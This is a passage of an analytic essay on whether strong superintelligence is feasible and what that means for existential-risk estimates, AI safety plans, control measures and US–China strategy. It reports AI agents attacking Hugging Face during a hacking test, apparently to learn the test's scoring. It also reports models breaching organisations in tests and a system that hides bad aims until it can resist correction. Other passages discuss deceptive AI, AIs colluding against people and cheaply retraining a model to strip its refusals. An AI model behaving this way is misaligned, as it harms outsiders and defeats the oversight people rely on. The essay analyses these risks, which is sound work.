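Thorstad finds the usual arguments for such a drop in risk unconvincing, but he leaves AI to a footnote because the question is too large for one paper. Riley Harris summarised the paper for the EA Forum, where a commenter objected that advanced AI is the main reason people believe in the time of perils. Another commenter replied that a paper should cover one topic and that a "godlike" AI that fixes everything is an unproven idea, but eventually agreed that AI deserved more than a footnote.

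The first commenter has a good point, because superintelligence is a leading candidate for ending the peril: it might arrive within a century and could work on every danger at once. Thorstad separately doubts whether machine intelligence will grow that far, but doubt alone doesn't support his conclusion about the value of reducing risk. Suppose there is a 5 per cent chance that superintelligence brings the risk down to 0.1 per cent within two centuries, and that otherwise it stays at 20 per cent forever. Cutting this century's risk by a tenth is then worth 0.05 × 16 + 0.95 × 0.1, or about 0.9 centuries, which is about nine times as much as if the risk were certain never to fall.

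That result depends on the world being extremely safe afterwards. If the later risk is 1 per cent a century, the same 5 per cent chance of a drop less than doubles the value. Protecting people from natural risks would not make the world safe enough, because Ord puts those risks at only one in 10,000 per century. Somebody would also have to stop every government and laboratory from misusing dangerous technology, including technology the superintelligence invents, for a thousand centuries.

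According to Thorstad, Bostrom suggests that a single entity could control civilisation and manage its risks. The entity would need power as well as intelligence. Several rival superintelligences might have the intelligence but use it to arm competing states. A single superintelligence could prevent wars, but it could also enforce bad values for a very long time.

### If nobody builds one

If strong superintelligence is infeasible, humanity loses a possible way to escape existential risk, but it also avoids one of the largest dangers. In *The Precipice* (2020), Ord put the risk from AI at about one in ten, more than half of his total existential risk of one in six. Without the AI risk, the total would be about 6.7 per cent a century, and the expected number of further centuries would be 14. These estimates are probably too optimistic, because AI well short of superintelligence could still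 cause a catastrophe.

Other things might end the peril instead. Thorstad examines three of them:

- **Wisdom.** Humanity might become more united and patient. But India and China each already contain more than 15 per cent of the world's people. Thorstad calculates that even if a country with only 5 per cent joined a world government, that government would have just 20 times as many people to protect as the country had before, and he thinks the risk has to fall by much more than that.
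- **Wealth.** Leopold Aschenbrenner's economic model predicts that richer societies will spend more on safety and eventually drive the risk towards zero. Thorstad considers this one of the best arguments, but he objects that the worst risks come from new technology rather than consumption. Safety technology can also be dangerous, since a device that deflects asteroids away from Earth could deflect one towards it.
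- **Space.** Settlements on other planets would protect humanity from asteroids and volcanoes, but for a long time they would do little against engineered pandemics or hostile AI.

Substantially higher intelligence could help with all three, for example by making countries richer or treaties easier to check. But it doesn't guarantee a lasting drop in risk, so pandemic defence, nuclear risk reduction and better institutions might have to keep it down for centuries.

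How people should work to reduce existential risks depends on whether they expect superintelligence to help soon. If a nuclear war has a 0.1 per cent chance of happening each year, the chance over 20 years is 2 per cent, and a government that expects superintelligence to remove the danger by then might be content with better hotlines and safer command systems. Over 500 years the chance is 39 per cent, which is a much stronger reason to shrink the arsenals. Similarly, a funder of pandemic defence who expects superintelligence in 2045 could buy one stock of protective equipment, while a funder who doesn't expect it should also pay to replace the stock and train the next generation of staff.

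Working on only one danger has a limited effect on survival. *Summary: Mistakes in the Moral Mathematics of Existential Risk*, which covers another paper by Thorstad, explains that reducing the risk from biology is worth much less when other risks are high. For instance, if engineered pandemics make up three percentage points of a 20 per cent risk per century, eliminating them raises the expected number of centuries only from 4 to 4.9, while halving every risk raises it to 9. Muñoz Morán, of the research group Rethink Priorities, has extended the model to include risks that change over time and protection that wears off, which makes it more useful for comparing actual projects.

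Pandemic defence can still be a good investment. Thorstad accepts that benefits to people alive today may justify some work on existential risk. Suppose a $10 billion programme lowered the chance of a pandemic that kills everyone by a tenth of a percentage point. With about eight billion people alive, it would save eight million lives on average, at $1,250 each. Nobody knows whether a particular programme would have that effect, but the case for it doesn't depend on the far future or on superintelligence.

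### Dangerous minds or dangerous technologies

Sotos (2021), in *On the Unimportance of Superintelligence*, argues that funders should concentrate on the dangerous technologies themselves even if superintelligence is coming. The harm a mind can do depends on what it can use, such as weapons, laboratories or communications, and a mind with no connection to the outside world can't hurt anyone. Stalin, with only human intelligence, could have a million people killed in two years because he controlled the Soviet security services. Sotos expects ordinary people with specialised software to become dangerous before any superintelligence does, because a superintelligence must excel at everything, including what the specialised software does.

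He estimates how long civilisation would last if N people were able to end it and each had a small chance P of doing so in any year:

median number of years = 0.693 / (N × P)

If 3,000 such people each have a one-in-a-million chance per year, the median wait is 231 years. Adding a superintelligence with the same chance would shorten it by 28 days. With 30,000 such people, the median wait would be 23 years, and adding the superintelligence would shorten it by less than seven hours.

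These results assume that a superintelligence is no more dangerous than one person. Sotos also considers one with a 5 per cent chance a year of ending civilisation, and says that this is equivalent to adding 50,000 dangerous people. But by his formula, it would cut the median in the first example from 231 years to about 13, which is an important change. He argues that 50,000 dangerous people are a more likely and more immediate prospect than software that wants to kill everyone, but that is a separate forecast that the formula doesn't support.

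His estimate of the danger from people may also be too high. He counts about 180,000 researchers who published regularly on genetic techniques between 2008 and 2015, and calculates that if each had a one-in-a-million chance a year of ending civilisation, civilisation's median survival time would be 3.8 years. On that assumption, civilisation had about a 14 per cent chance of surviving from 2015 until now.

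Sotos's practical advice is better than his argument that superintelligence is unimportant. Even a superintelligence might have to wait for materials that nobody has made yet, and good safeguards would give people time to stop it. The same safeguards protect against human attackers, so they are useful whether or not superintelligence arrives. But they can't replace work on AI itself, because a superintelligence might find a danger that nobody had thought to guard against.

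### What people can leave until later

MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) argue in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* that even if a friendly superintelligence is coming, people should not work only on making it friendly and leave everything else for it to solve. They accept that some work can wait, such as searching for new drugs by hand, which AI may soon do far faster. But people can't leave a problem to superintelligence if the problem comes first, or if the best chance to solve it will have passed by then.

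Such chances can disappear for several reasons. Treaties take years to negotiate, and early rules on autonomous weapons or outer space may last for decades. Some agreements are possible only while nobody knows who will win. The United States and China might each prefer a guaranteed 20 per cent of the world's power to a 20 per cent chance of all of it, so they could agree now to share. A country that already had a superintelligence would have little reason to sign.

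The first two columns of the table follow MacAskill and Moorhouse. The third considers a world with cheap human-level AI but no strong superintelligence.

| Challenge | When to prepare | If strong superintelligence never comes |
|---|---|---|
| AI takeover | Now | Smaller, but large groups of AI systems could still be dangerous |
| New weapons, including engineered diseases and drone swarms | Now | Remains, and people have to build the defences themselves |
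| Seizure of power by a small group | Now | Remains, because AI soldiers and officials need only be loyal and competent |
| Damage to public reasoning | Now | Remains, since AI can already out-persuade experts |
| Rights and welfare of digital minds | Now | Remains if human-level AI can have interests of its own |
| Ownership of resources in space | Now | Less urgent, because expansion would probably be slower |
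| Nanotechnology and ways to reshape human preferences | Mostly later | Probably arrive much later, with no superintelligence to help manage them |

Most of the challenges remain because MacAskill and Moorhouse's argument relies mainly on the amount of research AI does, which could grow enormously even if AI never became qualitatively better than human researchers. They estimate that total research effort would have to grow about 600-fold in ten years to produce a century of technological progress in that time, and they consider such progress likely. To show how hard this would be to govern, they imagine the events of 1925 to 2025 happening ten times as fast, with the Cuban missile crisis lasting 31 hours.

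If AI levelled off before it could replace researchers, institutions would have much more time to adapt. People would then have to do the work they had left to superintelligence, so MacAskill and Moorhouse are right to want at least a few experts on nanotechnology now.

### The cost of never building it

Some longtermists have the opposite worry, that humanity will survive but never build advanced AI. They argue that a civilisation without it could stagnate, remain exposed to natural disasters and never settle other star systems. If people could have had a vastly better future, losing it permanently would be an existential catastrophe too, even if nobody died.

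Suppose a future with advanced AI is worth 100 units and one without it is worth 1. Building it with a 20 per cent risk of extinction is worth 80 units on average, far more than never building it. But if waiting 50 years halves the risk, building it later is worth 90, minus a loss from the delay that is tiny if the future lasts millions of years. So the argument supports building advanced AI eventually, but gives little reason to hurry unless other risks are high. A ban doesn't give up the more valuable future either, if later generations can lift it.

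The argument also assumes that the better future depends on AI that people can build. If strong superintelligence is infeasible, people lose nothing by not having it, and human-level AI or better-organised groups might still slowly bring about much of the same future. Whether they have time depends on the state risks. At a risk of 0.1 per cent a century, humanity can expect to last about another 100,000 years, but at 20 per cent only 400.

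## Plans for AI safety and national strategy

If strong superintelligence is infeasible, nobody has to fear an AI that no human institution could correct. A strong superintelligence would by definition outperform large groups of people, including courts, companies and armies, at nearly every mental task, such as spotting mistakes and planning ahead. If its aims were bad, people might notice too late to stop it. Less capable AI systems can still do a lot of damage, but people have a much better chance of working out what went wrong, switching the systems off and changing the rules.

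### Dangers that don't need superintelligence

Someone planning a crime needs only competent advice, and AI at the level of an ordinary specialist could give it to millions of people. Rulers could replace officials and soldiers, who sometimes refuse orders, with AI systems that always obey.

Large numbers of AI agents are a problem even if each one is easy to understand. Suppose a company runs 10,000 agents that each take 1,000 actions a day, and one action in a million does serious harm, which makes ten harmful actions a day. If one person can review 1,000 actions a day, checking everything would take 10,000 reviewers. With 100 reviewers checking actions at random, the company would catch about one harmful action every ten days. The AI Futures Project argues that humanity faces a crisis even if true superintelligence is impossible, because people would still have to deal with minds that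 are as capable as the brightest humans, many times faster than humans, and available in any number.

OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 during a test of their hacking ability. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (2026) found that about 700 of some 1,200 agents joined the attack, apparently mainly to learn how the test's scoring worked. An article from the University of Sydney attributes the attack to a gross failure of security governance at OpenAI and finds no sign of an emerging superintelligence.

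The timing supports that reading. Hugging Face disclosed the attack three days after it ended, and four days later OpenAI worked out that its own agents had probably done it. A strong superintelligence that wanted to hide would presumably be harder to trace. But the incident is good evidence that systems well short of superintelligence already harm outsiders. Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026) also reports a similar failure at a rival company.

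### The power that AI confers

Nielsen (2025) argues in *ASI existential risk* that the central danger is the power that very capable AI confers, whether people or machines use it. He starts from Bostrom's "vulnerable world" hypothesis, that there may be a cheap, easily made technology that could end humanity. Nobody knows of one, and whether one is possible doesn't depend on AI. But if one is possible, AI that speeds up science could lead to its discovery sooner and put it within reach of more people.

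AI companies train their systems to refuse dangerous requests. Nielsen thinks this protection is unstable, because armies and some open-source groups will want systems without it, and because it is cheap to remove. The biologist Kevin Esvelt needed only a few hundred dollars to retrain an openly available model so that it gave far more help with dangerous biology.

Nielsen says the best reply to his argument is that societies usually deal with new dangers as they appear, and that thousands of inventions have become safe this way. He accepts that this will work for a while, but expects AI to move too fast for institutions later on. As an example of how wrong experts can be, he cites Admiral William Leahy, who taught physics and chemistry and assured President Truman that the atomic bomb would never go off. But one bad forecast is weak evidence that institutions generally fail. Nielsen also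 assumes that people have built a superintelligence. If AI instead levels off near the ability of a good scientist, institutions would have more time to prepare. They would still need to prepare, because good scientists invented nuclear weapons without AI.

Nielsen believes that much research on alignment, the work of making AI systems do what people intend, brings dangerous capabilities closer. In the 2010s, for example, Paul Christiano developed a training method in which people rate a system's answers and the system learns to give the kind they prefer. The method made ChatGPT polite enough to become a hugely popular product, which helped to start the race towards superintelligence.

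Suppose AI has a 10 per cent chance of disastrously escaping human control, and people have a 10 per cent chance of destroying themselves with technologies that AI helps them to invent. The chance of avoiding both is 81 per cent. Now suppose alignment research halves the first risk but also speeds AI up, leaving less time to prepare defences, so the second risk rises to 14 per cent. The chance of avoiding both rises slightly to 81.7 per cent. If the second risk rises to 16 per cent instead, the chance of avoiding both falls to 79.8 per cent.

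If strong superintelligence is infeasible, the risk of losing control might be only 2 per cent. If alignment research halved that risk but raised the other from 10 to 14 per cent, the chance of avoiding both would fall from 88.2 to 85.1 per cent. So Nielsen's objection is strongest in this case, provided that alignment research speeds AI up enough to raise the other risk that much, which nobody has measured.

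He suggests that people who work on safety ask whether their work makes AI companies more powerful or builds defences and better government elsewhere. He says he doesn't see a complete path to success. He expects enhanced humans to pose the same problem as AI, because they too would discover dangerous things faster.

### What safety researchers can rely on

How far AI goes beyond human ability changes which safety methods will work.

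| Question | If AI stays near expert level | If it becomes strongly superintelligent |
|---|---|---|
| Can people judge its work? | Experts can review samples and recognise most mistakes | People can check some things, such as proofs, but may not recognise a bad plan |
| Does trial and error work? | Developers can usually repair the damage and try again | The first serious failure might be permanent |
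| Can AI do the alignment research? | Yes, with people checking much of it | Only if trustworthy AI finishes the work before superintelligence arrives |

In their Knight First Amendment Institute essay, Narayanan and Kapoor rely mostly on defences outside the AI model, such as secure computer networks, audits and people who approve important decisions. They treat deception by AI as an engineering problem. Unlike victims of a human fraudster, developers can look inside the model that may be deceiving them, and better AI also makes deception easier to detect.

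The AI Futures Project agrees that such controls might work indefinitely if AI's capabilities stay modest. It compares them with a good password, which stops ordinary criminals but not a determined national intelligence agency. Intelligence agencies have excellent computer security and still worry about whether their staff secretly work for an enemy. By this analogy, once AI is far more capable than people, developers need to know that it has good aims as well as strong controls around it. The two sides disagree more about how capable AI will become than about control.

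The other main dispute is over trial and error. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine a robot sent to fetch paperclips as quickly as possible. If it ignored traffic laws or stole the paperclips, its makers would switch it off and redesign it long before anyone gave it an important job. This works well for faults that show up in small tasks, even rare ones, if there are enough test runs. But it would not catch a system that behaves well until it has enough power to resist correction, however many tests its makers ran.

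Tests also help only if companies run them. In 2025 the makers of the chatbot Grok released an update that led it to call itself "MechaHitler", which the AI Futures Project cites as proof that careful testing cannot be counted on. The example supports both sides, because the company had been careless, but it took the chatbot down and people could laugh about it afterwards.

Many researchers hope AI will solve alignment for them. In the plan that the AI Futures Project published in July 2026, developers stop at systems as capable as the best human geniuses and keep them in heavily guarded data centres, where the systems work on alignment for years. The blogger Scott Alexander, who helped write the plan, explains in *Introducing Plan A* (2026) that researchers would first need to get enough useful work out of imperfectly trustworthy AI to make it more trustworthy. Other AI systems and human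 monitors would watch everything it did.

Alignment research is hard to evaluate because it often lacks an endpoint as clear as a proof. Today's AI agents also do badly at such open-ended research. In a discussion of *AI 2040* on the Alignment Forum, one of the plan's authors concedes that making AI wise enough for the job may be very difficult, and mainly hopes that years of access to human-level systems will give people time to make progress. Those years are most likely if AI levels off near human level, but then there would be no superintelligence to align. The hardest case is a rapid climb past human level, because the AI systems doing this research would be out of date almost as soon as they were available.

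### Resilience or restriction

Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to build resilience, a society's ability to keep working after a shock. They would fund research into how criminals actually use AI, require companies to report failures, and strengthen the free press and the labour market. They also favour competition between AI companies and open release of models, but admit that these could make a superintelligence harder to control. They recommend going ahead cautiously and being ready to change course.

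Their strongest objections are to policies that limit powerful AI to a few organisations. The knowledge needed to build AI is already widespread, and training costs keep falling, so enforcement would require more and more surveillance. Dependence on a few organisations' models would also expose many users to the same faults, like those that let computer worms spread through Microsoft Windows in the 2000s. Defenders might lose tools for finding security holes while attackers trained their own. In his slide presentation *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan adds that restriction makes shocks more sudden, because a society that has kept dangerous capabilities scarce is not ready when they leak.

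The opposing proposals go further than most critics of AI would. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) propose a treaty to halt dangerous advances in AI until development can go ahead without risking catastrophe. The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* instead recommends slowing down so that superintelligence arrives in 2040 rather than 2030.

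The AI Futures plan depends on a deal between the United States and China that would work even if each expected the other to cheat. The two governments would jointly control the supply of new AI chips, track down existing ones and move nearly all of them to data centres that the other side could inspect. The forecasters think inspectors could find 98.5 per cent of existing chips. They estimate that a secret project using the other 1.5 per cent would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage. The two countries would then raise a shared limit on AI capability together.

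Alexander gives several reasons not to go slower. Arms control agreements break down. The nuclear deal with Iran barely lasted two years, and New START, the last treaty limiting US and Russian nuclear weapons, expired in 2026. Hidden projects also get closer to success each year, and better chips and algorithms eventually let small groups train dangerous AI. So even supporters of restriction think it would protect people only temporarily.

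According to *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, the plan would also make the research of leading training centres public, let companies in several countries reach similar levels, and allow new computing power to be destroyed if the deal collapsed. Letting many companies keep pace partly answers the complaint about monopoly, though two governments would still control the world's AI chips. Publishing research is harder to defend, because nobody can take back a published idea that turns out to be dangerous.

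The AI Futures Project says that if superintelligence is coming, wide diffusion of AI means nobody can respond quickly when something goes wrong, and there may be only one chance to get it right. A defender's AI might not help either, because if both sides' systems had bad aims, they could make a deal with each other at people's expense. Narayanan and Kapoor say that if superintelligence is not coming, restricting AI would reduce competition, weaken defences and delay benefits to protect against a threat that would never arise.

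Alexander says that if AI brings only a few useful innovations in the 2040s, he is wrong about everything and none of this matters. But it would still matter to governments that had adopted the plan, because they would already have paid for the inspections, moved the chips and given up trade secrets. A limit set at the level of human genius would do little further harm if AI never reached that level. A treaty that halts progress at today's level would do much more, because it would also stop ordinary improvements.

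Suppose a halt costs 1 per cent of world output for ten years, or about $12 trillion. If saving a life is worth $1 million, the halt has to save 12 million lives on average to be worthwhile. With eight billion people alive, it would do this by lowering the chance of extinction by 0.15 percentage points. Almost anyone who takes the danger seriously would think that worth the cost. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that restriction might raise the danger, in which case the high stakes would be a reason to oppose it.

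"AI as Normal Technology" calls catastrophic misalignment a "speculative" risk, meaning that the true risk may be zero and that research could show whether it is. It compares this risk to an asteroid that astronomers briefly gave a 2 per cent chance of hitting Earth in 2032, until better measurements ruled it out. The AI Futures Project answers that forecasters also disagree widely about nuclear war, and that in early 2020 many people dismissed the possibility of a Covid pandemic because it relied on unproven assumptions. Both comparisons are fair, but they differ in how much time there was. Astronomers had seven years to take more measurements, while a virus that doubles every few days can spread widely before better data arrives. Waiting for evidence about AI is therefore reasonable only if progress is slow, because fast progress would make the delay dangerous.

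Another criticism concerns the plan's promise that slowing down would still leave everyone rich. *FP! Week In Review #41*, an issue of an economics newsletter, calls it absurd to assume that growth would reach 50 per cent in 2032 and average 100 per cent a year through 2037, while employment fell to 12 per cent. At 100 per cent, the economy doubles every year. If the need to run experiments, build factories and obtain permits keeps growth well below that, there would be much less money to offset the deal's costs.

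The AI Futures Project nevertheless describes Narayanan and Kapoor as about 75 per cent allies. Both sides want companies to disclose more, report incidents and protect whistleblowers, and both favour international cooperation. Governments could pursue all of these measures before deciding who is right about superintelligence.

### Racing for the lead or spreading what exists

For states, the case for racing depends on whether a lead in AI grows or shrinks. *Modeling the geopolitics of AI development* argues that once AI has automated most AI research, the leader's advantage can only grow until it becomes decisive. Under the growth equation for AI software, whether the lead grows depends on whether growth accelerates. Suppose two countries follow the same path one year apart. If growth accelerates (r = 1.2), the leader's software is 32 times as efficient as its rival's after four years. If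 growth slows (r = 0.8), it is about 1.8 times as efficient after four years and 1.4 times after ten. If AI levels off completely, the follower catches up a year later.

Many American policymakers talk as if the first case were certain. Foreign Affairs' *The Myth of the AI Race* says the US government's 2025 action plan treats AI as a contest with a single finish line and a single winner. Segal is more careful in *The AI Balance of Power*, writing that superintelligence could arrive within three to five years if current trends continue, as many AI company leaders expect, and would then transform geopolitics.

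In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang accept that superintelligence would be decisive but urge the United States not to start a crash programme like the Manhattan Project (described in The Week, *The artificial general intelligence dilemma*, 2025). They expect rivals to sabotage any country that makes an aggressive bid for dominance. The threat of sabotage could keep the peace, as nuclear deterrence has, if every country can see what the others are doing. But a country that wrongly thought its rival was close to superintelligence might attack a data centre that was only running chatbots, so a race could lead to war even if strong superintelligence is impossible.

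Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn's essay *The Cost of the AGI Delusion* (2025) criticises the race to AGI. It opens with Sam Altman comparing his company's work to the Manhattan Project shortly before the release of GPT-5. Semafor's *Chasing AGI could backfire for US, experts say* (2025) reports two analysts' similar argument that China has concentrated on steady progress and wide use, especially in robotics, while Washington and Silicon Valley have been entranced by superintelligence. Asia Times warns that the United States could produce the best models and still fall behind in using them.

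Noema's *The Key To Winning The Global AI Race* argues that countries that spread a new technology most effectively have often outgrown those that invented it. Suppose AI makes tasks 20 per cent more productive, and a country uses it in 40 per cent of its work. Its productivity rises by 8 per cent. A rival with better AI, which adds 25 per cent, gains only 2.5 per cent if it uses it in a tenth of its work. Factories saw little benefit from electricity for almost 40 years after Edison's first power station, until their owners redesigned production around electric motors. AI use may be similarly shallow. Narayanan and Kapoor cite a survey in which 40 per cent of American adults used generative AI in 2024, but for at most 3.5 per cent of working hours.

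Governments that want to spread AI can train workers, publish government data, improve the electricity grid and clarify who is liable when AI causes harm. Most of this will still be useful if superintelligence comes, but it won't protect a country whose rival builds it first. In CFR's *The AI Trilemma*, Sebastian Mallaby describes the view that it is "game over" once somebody has superintelligence. He thinks this view is especially common at Anthropic, and answers that armies, ministries and companies would still need time to put the best model to use. Elsewhere he has dismissed the goal of superintelligence as the "singularity delusion". Slow adoption is a good argument about a chatbot, but a weaker one about a system that could outthink the organisations trying to adopt it.

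If superintelligence doesn't come, a country that raced for it will have spent heavily on a lead that soon disappears, and may have weakened its safety rules to go faster. Newport's *Superintelligence is a fairy tale but chasing it can still cause harm* argues that people who think humanity's fate depends on winning care less about the damage they do on the way. Other countries may not even be in the same race. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* quotes Samm Sacks of the think tank New America, who says that in Washington you can "attach the word China to anything" and get it done. Asia Society's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* argues that several countries can win at once, because success depends on how widely each of them uses AI.

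Jake Sullivan and Tal Feldman's *Geopolitics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (reprinted by Kritik Bakış, 2026) describes eight possible worlds instead of choosing one forecast. The worlds combine two possible answers to each of three questions: whether AI is heading for superintelligence or for something more uneven, whether rivals can easily copy breakthroughs, and whether China is really racing for the frontier. The benefit of racing is clearest in the two worlds where superintelligence is coming and copying is hard, and even there the winner has to be able to control what it builds. According to a summary by the Mexican university UDLAP, Sullivan and Feldman recommend planning for the most likely world and then testing each policy against more dangerous ones.

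Other groups give similar advice. *AI National Security Scenarios*, a workshop report, recommends that governments prepare for everything up to superintelligence within five years. The Centre for Future Generations' *Advanced AI possible futures* includes a plateau among its scenarios. Export controls on chips show why it is useful to test a plan against more than one scenario. If superintelligence is near, the controls could give the country imposing them valuable time. If AI levels off, the rival country eventually makes its own chips and the country that imposed the controls has lost a customer.

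### What governments and companies assume in late 2026

Officials now talk seriously about superintelligence but have committed to little. On 29 September 2026 President Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed a "White House Accord on Super Intelligence". The Associated Press report *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026) says it covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee. The accord is voluntary, and Trump also promised never to "stifle" AI. Its measures would help with ordinary AI accidents but are far too weak to stop a superintelligence, so despite its name the accord fits the more modest forecast better.

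Company leaders are more divided. On 12 September Dario Amodei called on the industry to pace the development of its most advanced systems, and committed Anthropic to letting outside evaluators work inside the company. ANI's *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development...* (2026) reports that Altman agreed and promised to match that commitment. Mark Zuckerberg implied that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary, although Meta had delayed one of its own models over safety. Competition still limits what a company will do alone. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reports that in February Anthropic dropped a pledge to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate, and said it would not pause without a significant lead over its competitors.

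Investment plans are weaker evidence about superintelligence than their size suggests. Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft planned to spend about $725 billion on data centres and other equipment in 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion in 2026* (2026). To recover that over five years, they need about $145 billion a year, before paying for electricity and staff. They could earn that without superintelligence, by selling cheap expert-level work. An investor who expects AI to level off soon might still build the data centres, but would worry more about competitors with equally good models driving prices down.

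In late September the United States and China also agreed to hold regular talks on AI and to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents. Axios's *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026) uses the American name for the talks, which Beijing calls the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". The channel could be useful whether or not AI becomes superintelligent. If agents like those that attacked Hugging Face broke into a Chinese power company, Beijing would first want to know whether Washington had sent them.
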